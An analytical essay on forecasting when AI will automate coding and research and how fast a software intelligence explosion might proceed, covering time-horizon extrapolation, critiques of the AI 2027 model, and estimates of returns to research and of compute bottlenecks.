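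The argument depends on how success rates change on very long tasks. Suppose an AI has a 1 in 10,000 chance of making a fatal mistake for each hour of human work a task involves. Its success rate falls to 80% on tasks of about 2,200 hours and to 50% on tasks of about 6,900 hours. Halving the error rate doubles both horizons, but neither becomes infinite as long as the error rate stays above zero at every length.

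The AI Futures Project thinks a very capable AI might have a finite but enormous horizon, but considers this less likely. It assumes the AI gets more time and computing power on longer tasks, in proportion to what people would need, and so has more chances to notice and correct its mistakes. An AI with time for 100 independent attempts would need only about a 2% chance per attempt to exceed 80% overall, provided it could recognise a success, which is hardest on projects whose results are difficult to judge.

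Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* argues that superexponential progress has already begun on software tasks where an AI can test its own work. The AI can keep trying, so it can usually recover from a bad decision. On many other tasks, it still has trouble recognising its mistakes. If this is right, a single value of *d* may not fit all coding tasks.

Even if the horizon must eventually become infinite, its growth doesn't have to accelerate soon. With the same 12-hour horizon and 4-month doubling time, if *d* is 0.9 from the start, the horizon reaches one working year in 22 months and becomes infinite in 40. If doublings stay at 4 months until the horizon reaches one working year, and *d* is 0.9 only after that, it takes 30 and 70 months instead. Both curves are consistent with the argument that the horizon must become infinite. The AI Futures Project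 concedes that growth could stay close to exponential until shortly before the end, though it expects the acceleration to become noticeable earlier.

The argument also doesn't by itself give a reason to expect automated coding sooner. If a forecaster thinks a one-year horizon is enough, the exponential curve can already reach it. The claim that a fully general AI would have an infinite horizon adds a later milestone but doesn't bring the one-year horizon any closer. A physicist commenting on the AI Futures Project's blog made a similar objection, that a superhuman AI needs only a horizon longer than anything one person could achieve in a lifetime. In the same example, with *d* at 1, reaching a horizon of 40 working years would take 51 months.

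The AI Futures Project's second argument is more informative about timing. Long projects mostly require planning, breaking work into parts and correcting errors, and people use these skills repeatedly within one project. Short tasks depend more on separate pieces of specialist knowledge. An AI that learns to manage a one-year project may therefore already have most of what it needs for a two-year one.

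Lifland tried to estimate this by comparing how hard different jumps felt, without checking what his comparisons implied for the forecast. Comparing the jump from one to four hours with the jump from one to four weeks implied a *d* of 0.93, which makes the longer jump about two-thirds as hard. Comparing one to four weeks with one to four years implied 0.7, which makes the longer jump 13% as hard. No constant *d* matches both comparisons, and he settled on a median of 0.92, partly because 0.7 fitted past horizons poorly. These are one programmer's impressions, and he called them weak evidence, but there was little else to use.

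### titotal's critique

In June 2025 a physicist who blogs under the name titotal published a critique of the *AI 2027* model. One objection was that the time until the horizon becomes infinite, *D*/(1 − *d*), does not depend on the starting horizon, and is 45 months with the model's central values. If the starting horizon were 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, the accelerating curve would reach Lifland's 10-year requirement only eight months later. With a constant doubling time, the same change would delay it by more than 13 years.

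The AI Futures Project replied that a forecaster who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling, because the time a doubling takes depends on how capable AI already is. If *d* is 0.9 and the doubling from 15 to 30 minutes takes 4.5 months, the doubling from 7.5 to 15 minutes must take 5 months. A forecast starting from 7.5 minutes would then reach an infinite horizon after 50 months instead of 45.

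This answers the nanosecond example but is less helpful with measurement error. Forecasters take the doubling time from METR's chart. If every horizon on that chart were twice as long as it should be, the measured doubling time would still be 4.5 months, and correcting the horizons would leave the infinite horizon 45 months away. But a 10% error in the doubling time would move that date by 4.5 months.

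titotal also extended the model backwards from 2025 and compared it with earlier data. The accelerating curve fitted past horizons badly. The model also implied that AI had made research slower in earlier years than it would have been with no AI at all, which contradicted the forecasters' own estimates.

The AI Futures Project traced much of this to a mistake in its code. The program was supposed to interpolate only the part of the research multiplier above 1, on a logarithmic scale, but it interpolated the whole multiplier. Halfway from 1.1 to 8.5, it gave √(1.1 × 8.5), or 3.06, instead of 1 + √(0.1 × 7.5), or 1.87. The program therefore greatly overestimated how much AI would speed up research before reaching the superhuman level. Correcting the mistake made the median date nine months later.

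With the mistake fixed, the accelerating curve matched past horizons much better, while the exponential curve did not fit the earliest models. The AI Futures Project admitted that the improvement was partly luck, since it had not checked the fit before publication. It also put limited weight on the comparison because METR's early data are noisy and come from different kinds of tasks.

titotal pointed out that a widely shared graph of the *AI 2027* forecast did not come from the model, and the AI Futures Project agreed that it should have used an actual model run or labelled the graph more clearly. It also agreed that the RE-Bench part of the second model served little purpose, and later dropped it. Correcting all the problems found by titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, along with a few smaller ones, moved Lifland's median in the time-horizon model from August 2027 to November 2029.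 The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

titotal thought that people should not base important decisions on a model with so little theoretical or empirical support. The AI Futures Project answered that people have to make such decisions anyway, and that a flawed model combined with judgement is better than judgement alone. That is a reasonable defence of building models. But a coding error that moves the median by nine months also shows how easily a detailed simulation can hide a mistake, particularly when nobody has compared its output with the past.

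### The later models

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced both earlier models in December. It forecasts the arrival of an "automated coder", an AI that can replace a company's entire coding staff. This milestone is somewhat easier to reach than a superhuman coder. The model still uses METR's trend to set the effective compute required, then simulates how compute, human researchers and AI assistance affect how quickly developers reach that level.

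The new model moved the median date for a superhuman coder from 2027 or 2028 to 2032. The AI Futures Project attributed most of the delay to better modelling of how AI speeds up research before coding is fully automated. These modelling changes affected its views more than all the new evidence since April.

The new model is still very sensitive to *d*. With its default settings, changing *d* from 0.92 to 1 moves the date of superintelligence (AI far better than the best people at nearly all mental work) from July 2034 to after 2045. With settings chosen to produce an early takeoff, changing *d* from 0.85 to 1 moves the date from December 2027 to November 2034.

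The simple formula explains part of this. If the first doubling takes 5.5 months, an 80% horizon of half an hour takes 55 months to grow to 125 years with *d* at 0.92 and 104 months with *d* at 1, a difference of about four years. The difference can be larger in the full model, because the delayed doublings may fall in a period of slower compute growth.

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) presents an alternative model with eight parameters instead of 33. Its author suspects that time horizon is too poorly defined to determine *d*, and that more direct measures, such as how much AI speeds up work, could narrow the range of dates.

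### What changed the forecasts in 2026

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought the dates forward again. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its forecasters, moved his median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both had switched to METR's new task suite, added recent models and shortened their estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 (Kokotajlo) and 4.5 (Lifland). Kokotajlo also cut the required 80% horizon from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

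A reply from the AI Futures Project to a reader lets us estimate how much each change mattered. In Kokotajlo's version of the model, lengthening the doubling time from 4 to 4.5 months delays the automated coder's arrival from June to October 2028. Raising the requirement from one year to Lifland's 125 years then delays it to December 2029. This second delay is 14 months for seven doublings of the requirement, or two months per doubling.

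Cutting the requirement from three years to one removes 1.6 doublings. At two months per doubling, the date comes about three months sooner, or slightly more because earlier doublings take longer. Shortening the doubling time from 5.5 to 4 months brings the date forward by about 12 months, if the effect is roughly proportional. The lower requirement therefore accounts for perhaps a fifth of Kokotajlo's 18-month shift, and new estimates of the trend account for most of the rest. Lifland's forecast moved at least as far with no change to the requirement, which supports this breakdown.

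Not all of the new trend estimates reflected new evidence of faster progress, however. The AI Futures Project shortened its estimate of the doubling time partly because of METR's new task suite and its own further analysis of older results. Costa's comparison of METR's two suites suggests that much of the difference between their trends since 2023 comes from the change of test. Claude Opus 4.6 shortened Kokotajlo's forecast through both kinds of revision, by raising the latest point on the trend and leading him to lower the requirement.

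The remaining disagreement over the requirement, one year versus 125 years, is mostly about what the work involves. Lifland thinks an automated coder needs to be more reliable than Kokotajlo thinks it does. They also measure the length of a task differently when many people work on it in parallel. METR's data cannot settle either question.

### Forecasting from speed-ups and revenue

In its second update of 2026, the AI Futures Project wrote that the time-horizon method has "huge weaknesses". It is unclear which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does, and people disagree widely about the acceleration. The project therefore added two other ways of setting the requirement and gave the most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers.

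The simplest version assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's central estimates were a current uplift of 2x, a doubling time of 5 months, and a required uplift of 20x. Uplift minus 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Raising the requirement to 32x, the value in the full model, adds less than four months. The requirement therefore affects the date much less than it does when extrapolating time horizons.

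The current level is harder to establish. An earlier METR study found uplifts of 1.04x to 1.2x, which METR thought were too low because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. A survey of Anthropic's staff in April 2026 gave an average of 4x, though employees may have overestimated the benefit. The forecast depends heavily on this disputed starting value. With the same doubling time and requirement, uplift would reach the required level in 13 months if it is now 4x, and in 44 months if it is now 1.04x.

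The third method relates AI companies' revenue to the ECI. The leading company's revenue has grown tenfold for every 15-point rise in the ECI, and the forecasters guess how much revenue a company would have when it first develops an automated coder. All three methods give similar dates, which Kokotajlo took as a reason to be somewhat more confident.

The agreement between the three methods is weaker evidence than agreement between independent forecasts would be, because the same people chose the inputs for all three. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that these people may have unconsciously favoured values that confirmed their existing views. Lifland had also seen results from the simple uplift model before he set his inputs for it.

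The update also clarified that the forecasts now assume AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. The earlier forecasts had left unclear whether they allowed for government action to slow it down. If governments or companies deliberately slow development and the automated coder arrives later than forecast, the delay would not show that the forecasters had chosen the wrong *d*.

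## Forecasting the speed of takeoff from past returns to research

After estimating when AI research will be automated, a forecaster still has to estimate how fast AI would improve from then on. Forecasters usually do this by comparing past growth in software efficiency with growth in the research on that software. Both growth rates are uncertain, so the same record can support a forecast of explosive growth or of a slowdown.

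### The research equation

The economist Charles Jones proposed the standard equation in 1995 to describe innovation in the whole economy. For AI, let *A* be software efficiency, which doubles when a model needs half as much compute to reach the same performance. Let *R* be research input, such as the number of researchers. Then

d*A*/d*t* = θ × *A*^(1−*b*) × *R*^*c*

where θ is a constant. The exponent *b* describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If *b* is 0, a fixed number of researchers can keep efficiency growing by the same percentage every year, and if *b* is positive, that percentage falls as efficiency rises. The exponent *c* describes how well people can do research in parallel. If *c* is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. If *c* is 0.5, they make only 1.4 times as much, perhaps because they duplicate one another's work. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker's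 forecast of slower compute growth uses the same equation, with β and λ in place of *b* and *c*.

Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate of efficiency:

*g*_A = θ × *R*^*c* / *A*^*b*

If efficiency and research input both grow steadily, the left-hand side is constant, so *R*^*c* and *A*^*b* must grow at the same rate. The first grows at *c* times the growth rate of research input, *g*_R, and the second at *b* times *g*_A. The returns to research, *r*, are therefore

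*r* = *c*/*b* = *g*_A/*g*_R

Under steady growth, cumulative research input grows as fast as current input, so efficiency doubles *r* times for each doubling of either.

Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so *R* is proportional to *A*. The growth rate of efficiency is then proportional to *A*^(*c*−*b*). If *r* is above 1, *c* is larger than *b* and the growth rate rises as efficiency rises. If *r* is below 1, the growth rate falls, and if *r* is exactly 1, growth stays exponential.

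Each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(*b*−*c*) times as long as the one before. This ratio has the same role as the factor *d* in forecasts of the time horizon. It depends on *c* as well as *r*, so a forecaster who knows only *r* can tell whether growth would accelerate, but not how sharply. With *r* at 1.6, for example, each doubling takes 0.77 times as long as the last if *c* is 1, and 0.90 times as long if *c* is 0.4.

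### How errors in the growth rates affect *r*

In the following illustration, research input doubles every year while people do the research. The last two columns show what happens after AI takes over the research, if *c* is 1 and the first doubling of efficiency takes two months.

| Past efficiency gain per year | *r* | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time for a 1,000-fold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
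| 1.5x | 0.6 | 1.64 | 36 years |
| 3x | 1.6 | 0.77 | 8 months |
| 6x | 2.6 | 0.65 | 6 months |

The inputs are invented, but published estimates of algorithmic progress differ at least as much. If research input doubled yearly, the interval of 1.8x to 6.4x from Ho and colleagues would put *r* between 0.8 and 2.7, while the 1.12x that Whitfill's objection might imply would put it at about 0.2. Data this rough are therefore consistent both with progress that accelerates (*r* above 1) and with progress that slows (*r* below 1).

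Errors in estimating past progress matter most near the threshold. The forecast time for a 1,000-fold gain differs by only about two months between past progress of 3x and 6x a year, but by decades between 1.5x and 3x.

Research input is uncertain too. If efficiency grew 3x a year, *r* is 2.7 if research input grew 1.5x a year and only 1.0 if it grew 3x. When the errors in the two growth rates are independent and fairly small, they combine approximately as

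(error in *r* / *r*)² = (error in *g*_A / *g*_A)² + (error in *g*_R / *g*_R)²

If the growth rates have standard errors of 40% and 30%, *r* has a standard error of about 50%. Even one standard error either side of an estimate of 1.6 would then span 0.8 to 2.4.

### Estimates from other software

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, estimated *r* for several kinds of software. Their best data came from Stockfish, an open-source chess program. They converted its gains in playing strength into equivalent savings of computing power, which gave 255 measurements of efficiency. They measured research input by the number of tests developers ran each day on the project's testing platform. They then fitted the research equation with random variation added, and allowed for occasional jumps because a switch to a neural network had suddenly improved the program in 2020.

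The fit gave 0.48 for *b*, 0.39 for *c* and 0.83 for *r*, with a standard error of 0.15 for *r*. The estimate of *r* is below the threshold by only a little more than one standard error. Dividing the average growth rate of efficiency (55% a year) by that of testing (23% a year) instead gives 2.4, well above the threshold.

The two results differ because the simple division assumes steady growth. According to the fitted equation, testing that grew 23% a year could sustain efficiency growth of only about 19% a year. Efficiency grew much faster because improvements were easier to find early on, and with *c* so low, progress takes a long time to slow to its sustainable pace. AI research may not have been in a steady state either.

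For four other fields, Erdil and colleagues knew only the overall gain in efficiency over one period. They measured research input by the number of people publishing in the field. Because a single observation cannot determine *b* and *c*, they started from a broad prior and updated it on the observed gain. The prior for *r* had a median of 1 and a 90% interval from 0.03 to 37.5.

| Field | Doubling time of efficiency | Median *r* (90% interval) | Ratio of growth rates |
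|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision, 2012 to 2022 | 9 months | 1.4 (0.8 to 2.4) | 1.5 |
| Reinforcement learning, 2015 to 2019 | 11 months | 1.6 (0.5 to 3.7) | 1.7 |
| Logic-problem (SAT) solvers, 1997 to 2018 | 2 years | 3.5 (1.3 to 6.9) | 4.2 |
| Linear programming, 1998 to 2018 | 6.3 years | 1.1 (0.2 to 3.1) | 1.5 |

All four medians are above 1, but only the interval for SAT solvers excludes values below 1, and the evidence behind it is weak. Erdil and colleagues inferred the two-year doubling time for SAT solvers by combining another paper's statement that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware with the usual two-year doubling time of Moore's law. The medians are also close to the ratios of growth rates, the measure that was nearly three times too high for chess. If that ratio were too high by the same factor for computer vision, *r* would be about 0.5.

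Another analysis in their paper raises a more basic doubt about whether the measured input caused the progress, which any calculation of *r* has to assume. They reexamined data on productivity and research in the United States from 1948 to 2014, and estimated *r* at about 0.25. The two series had a correlation of 0.974, so the 66 yearly observations contained about as much information for separating *b* from *c* as three uncorrelated ones would. They could not even rule out that the chosen measure of research had no effect on productivity (p = 0.13).

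This assumption is doubtful in AI, where companies hired more researchers and also gave them much more compute for experiments. A forecaster who counts only researchers credits them with the contribution of compute, and so overestimates the returns to their work.

### From *r* to the speed of a takeoff

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) of the research organisation Forethought turned estimates like these into a forecast. Their scenario starts when AI can fully automate AI research. They estimate a roughly 60% chance that software improvements would then compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and a roughly 20% chance that they would compress more than ten. A year of AI progress here means the total from compute and software together at recent rates. If effective compute normally grows 13x a year,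 three years of progress would require software to become about 2,200 times as efficient, and ten years would require it to become more than 100 billion times as efficient.

The practical effect of such gains is even less certain. Davidson and Houlden cite a guess by Ryan Greenblatt that a million-fold gain might allow 1,000 times as many AI researchers, each thinking four times as fast and considerably more capable. A company with 30,000 AI researchers that think 30 times as fast as people would then have 30 million that think 120 times as fast. Davidson and Houlden call their model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in its specific numbers.

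Other forecasters had lower expectations in 2025. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites a METR survey in which the median expert gave a 20% chance that the growth of effective compute would triple by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8%. They answered a different question, though, because their probabilities account for the chance that AI does not automate research by then, while Forethought's forecast assumes that it does.

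### Can research labour replace compute?

AI researchers still need compute to test their ideas. If the number of AI researchers grew 1,000-fold while the available compute stayed the same, most of them might be unable to run useful experiments.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) studied this question using an elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily research labour can replace compute. If σ is above 1, labour can make up for a shortage of compute, for example by choosing and designing experiments better. If σ is below 1, research needs both, and the scarcer one increasingly limits progress. The table shows how much total research input would rise if labour grew 1,000-fold and compute stayed fixed, assuming both started with equal weight.

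| σ | Rise in research input | Condition for explosive growth |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 330x | *r* above 1 |
| 1 | 32x | *r* above 2 |
| 0.89 | 16x | *b* below 0 |
| 0.5 | 2x | *b* below 0 |
| 0 | None | *b* below 0 |

When *b* is below 0, ideas get easier to find as efficiency rises. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, because growth would explode even with a constant number of human researchers. σ can therefore matter more for takeoff forecasts than the exact value of *r*.

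They estimated σ from how much labour and compute OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek used between 2014 and 2024, with 27 observations that each cover one company in one year. If labour and compute substitute easily for each other, a company should use much more compute per employee when compute becomes cheaper relative to wages. In their baseline version, σ is the percentage by which compute per employee rises when wages rise 1% relative to the price of compute. The estimate was 2.58, which suggests that compute would not hold back automated research.

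The second version replaces raw compute with the number of experiments a company can run at nearly the size of its largest models. It estimates σ at −0.10. The theory does not allow a negative σ, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without more experiments.

The same price trends support opposite answers. Chips became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on compute, which looks like substituting compute for labor. But the largest models grew so quickly that the cost of a single near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. Companies spent a larger share on experiments even as they became more expensive, which is what one would expect if research cannot do without them.

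Both answers are uncertain. Whitfill and Wu had no direct series for research compute, so they assumed that it was always one-third of training compute, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. Their second version therefore holds the number of frontier experiments constant by assumption, a weakness they acknowledge. Training compute also appears on both sides of that regression, which probably helps explain its nearly perfect fit (R² of 0.98). Epoch AI later estimated that experiments used about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, and final training runs 10%. The definitions may differ, and a ratio that was wrong by the same factor every year would not change the estimates of σ, but a ratio that changed over time could change them.

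The baseline result also depends on how they measured the price of compute. When they calculated it differently in one robustness check, σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89. They describe the results of their checks as qualitatively similar, but this estimate is below 1, while the baseline is above it. The lower estimate is still within about one standard error of 1.

A σ slightly below 1 allows a large temporary acceleration but not an endless one. With equal starting weights and σ at 0.89, additional labour could eventually raise research input about 300-fold before fixed compute prevented further increases. The condition for explosive growth concerns long-run behaviour, so a forecaster interested in the first year of automated research also needs to know how far away the limit is.

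### What past data cannot show

Automation could increase research labour far more than companies ever have. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* estimates that staff at leading AI companies grows roughly 2x to 3x a year. At 2x, a 1,000-fold increase would take ten years, and companies would also gain chips and data in that time. A takeoff forecast may assume the same increase within months and with fixed compute. The exponent *c* could then be lower, because a million AI researchers may duplicate more work than a thousand people do. It could also be higher if AI systems coordinate better. We can't tell from existing data, because no company has had a research workforce of that size.

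Software efficiency must also have some limit, because a model needs at least some computation to learn anything. As efficiency approaches the limit, further gains get harder and *r* falls towards zero. Suppose *r* starts at 1.6 and falls by 0.1 with every doubling of efficiency, *c* is 1, and the first doubling takes two months. Doublings get shorter until the seventh and eighth, which take about three weeks each, so a forecaster who observed the first six would see only acceleration. The first 1,000-fold gain takes ten and a half months, compared with eight if *r* had stayed constant, but the fifteenth doubling alone takes nearly five years.

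Nobody knows where the limit on efficiency is. A co-author of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* said in reply to a comment that the paper's estimates of the limit came from interviewing people about how far efficiency could rise beyond that of the human brain. The co-author agreed that the simulations should use a much wider range, which would give more weight to very dramatic takeoffs.

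The simple equation also treats every gain in efficiency as a proportional gain in research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) distinguishes between better technology that lets the same compute supply more AI research and better technology that reduces the share of research tasks only people can do. The tasks in this model are complements, so extra AI labour on tasks that AI already does becomes less and less useful while people remain a bottleneck elsewhere. Past improvements in training efficiency provide little information about how fast the human-only share will shrink. The model leaves out bottlenecks in training and experimental compute, so it cannot settle the disagreement between Whitfill and Wu's two versions.

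### How strong the feedback was in 2026

In September 2026 Tom Cunningham and eight other economists tried to measure the feedback while people still did much of the research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* defines a self-sustaining acceleration as one that would continue without any growth in human researchers, training compute or other outside inputs. In simplified notation, the condition is

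*r* × *u* × *v* > 1

Here *u* is the proportional rise in research input from one additional ECI point, and *v* is the number of ECI points gained when efficiency rises by a factor of e (about 2.7). Their product, *u* × *v*, is the percentage rise in research input from a 1% rise in efficiency. In the simple case of full automation, this product equals 1 and the condition becomes *r* > 1.

Cunningham and his co-authors set *r* to 1 because they estimated that efficiency and research input both grow about 3x a year. They estimated *v* at 6.5 from the relation between models' ECI scores and training compute, assuming that more efficient algorithms raise capability as much as additional compute does. The feedback would then be self-sustaining if one ECI point raised research productivity by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%.

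For a rough estimate of the actual figure, they used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points more. Studies at the time of the earlier release had not conclusively shown that AI made engineers more productive at all. In 2026 Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain. Spread over 16 points, that is

ln 4 / 16 = 0.087

or about 9% per point. The economists concluded that the feedback was "not currently strong enough" to sustain an acceleration but appeared to be strengthening. They also thought 9% was probably too high, because staff may overestimate the benefit and because labour is only one of the inputs to research.

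With these values, *r* × *u* × *v* is 0.56, which is well below 1 but depends on an uncertain *r*. One of the estimates of algorithmic progress they list is 10x a year for all stages of training. The table shows the result of replacing 3x with that estimate while research input still grows 3x a year.

| Algorithmic progress per year | *r* | Feedback, 4x productivity gain | Feedback, 2x productivity gain |
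|---|---|---|---|
| 3x | 1.0 | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| 10x | 2.1 | 1.18 | 0.59 |

The highest estimates of progress and of the productivity gain put the feedback above the threshold of 1. I would not read this as evidence that the threshold has been crossed, because it takes the upper end of both estimates, but the gap below the threshold is smaller than the uncertainty in the inputs.

An error in research input could have the opposite effect. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. The calculation leaves out this growth because nobody outside the companies knows how much they spend on running these models internally. If that use had made up 10% of research spending on average and kept growing at that pace for a year, research input would have grown nearly 7x instead of 3x, and an efficiency gain of 3x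 would imply an *r* of only about 0.6.

The gain per point may also have risen recently, which the 9% average would not show. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last nine of the 16 points, each of those points would have raised productivity by about 15%, enough to reach the threshold. Productivity measurements for successive models could test this, but the economists had only two rough data points.

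Even feedback above 1 might not last. Suppose that training a model takes two processes, each using half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. If AI makes that process 100 times as efficient, total compute falls by only about half. Progress would speed up and then stall, unless AI also learned to improve the other process. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* calls such episodes "growth spurts". These spurts are most likely where programs can easily check results, as in making existing code run faster, and where efficiency is already close to a natural ceiling, as with code that uses 50% of a chip's capacity and so can improve at most twofold.

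*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent that optimises an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples. The comparison comes from a common observation that AI agents contribute to research but pick only the low-hanging fruit. If so, a forecaster who extrapolated from the agents' first successes would overestimate later ones.

Feedback through the economy could make up for weak feedback through software. More capable AI brings in revenue and investment, which pay for more compute, and this raises capability even if *r* is below 1. A forecast based on *r* alone leaves out this process, which is slower than software feedback because companies have to build data centres and chip factories.

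### The laboratories' own measures

AI companies have begun to publish figures on how much AI contributes to their research. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, Anthropic reported that Claude writes 80% of the company's code, up from less than 5% before the preview release of its coding agent, Claude Code, and that code output per person has grown eightfold. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how AI went from chatbots that supplied short snippets in 2023 to agents that write entire files. When Anthropic compared AI and human decisions about how to proceed with research, Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for the Claude models of 2025.

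OpenAI published how much its researchers spend on coding agents. In the chart that Willison (2026) reproduces, the median researcher spent almost nothing in February, about $150 a day in June and about $600 a day by late August. Willison guesses that spending rose steeply from late July because staff gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra.

None of these figures can replace *g*_A in the equation. Like spending on agents, lines of code are closer to research input than to efficiency, and a company can produce eight times as much code without making eight times as much progress. Gains at Anthropic are smaller on measures closer to results: fourfold in the staff's own estimate of productivity and 1.9-fold in METR's measure of capability growth. These numbers cover different periods and are not strictly comparable, but they are consistent with other inputs limiting the benefit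 of faster coding.

The same idea fits Naam's argument that OpenAI's agents improved only slowly at 80% reliability, even as researchers used them far more. How much this slow improvement matters for takeoff depends on how reliable agents must be to automate research. Extra output from unreliable agents may add little to *R* if people have to check every result, but a 50% success rate may be good enough if programs can do the checking.

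The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of performance as fast as possible, allows a more direct comparison of effort and results. So far, 82 improvements have made training 33 times as fast. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans* reports METR's estimate that a 1% speed-up takes people about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500. METR based this very uncertain estimate on interviews with two contributors and an AI model's assessment of each improvement. It then let six AI models try to improve on a record from March 2026, with up to $10,000 of compute. AI agents have made only small contributions to the contest so far. Repeating the test with newer models would show whether the cost of a 1% improvement falls as AI gets better or rises as the easy improvements run out.

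Even a confirmed acceleration at the laboratories would not show that *r* is above 1. When AI adds to research input, efficiency grows faster at first whatever the value of *r*, and a low *r* slows that growth only later, as ideas get harder to find. Suppose that research input suddenly rises fourfold and efficiency grows 1.9 times as fast as before, which implies a *c* of about 0.46. If research input then grows in proportion to efficiency and *r* is only 0.6, growth would return to its old rate only after efficiency had risen about eightfold. If efficiency had been tripling each year before the speed-up, this would take about 17 months, and the company would be improving its software faster than before throughout that time.
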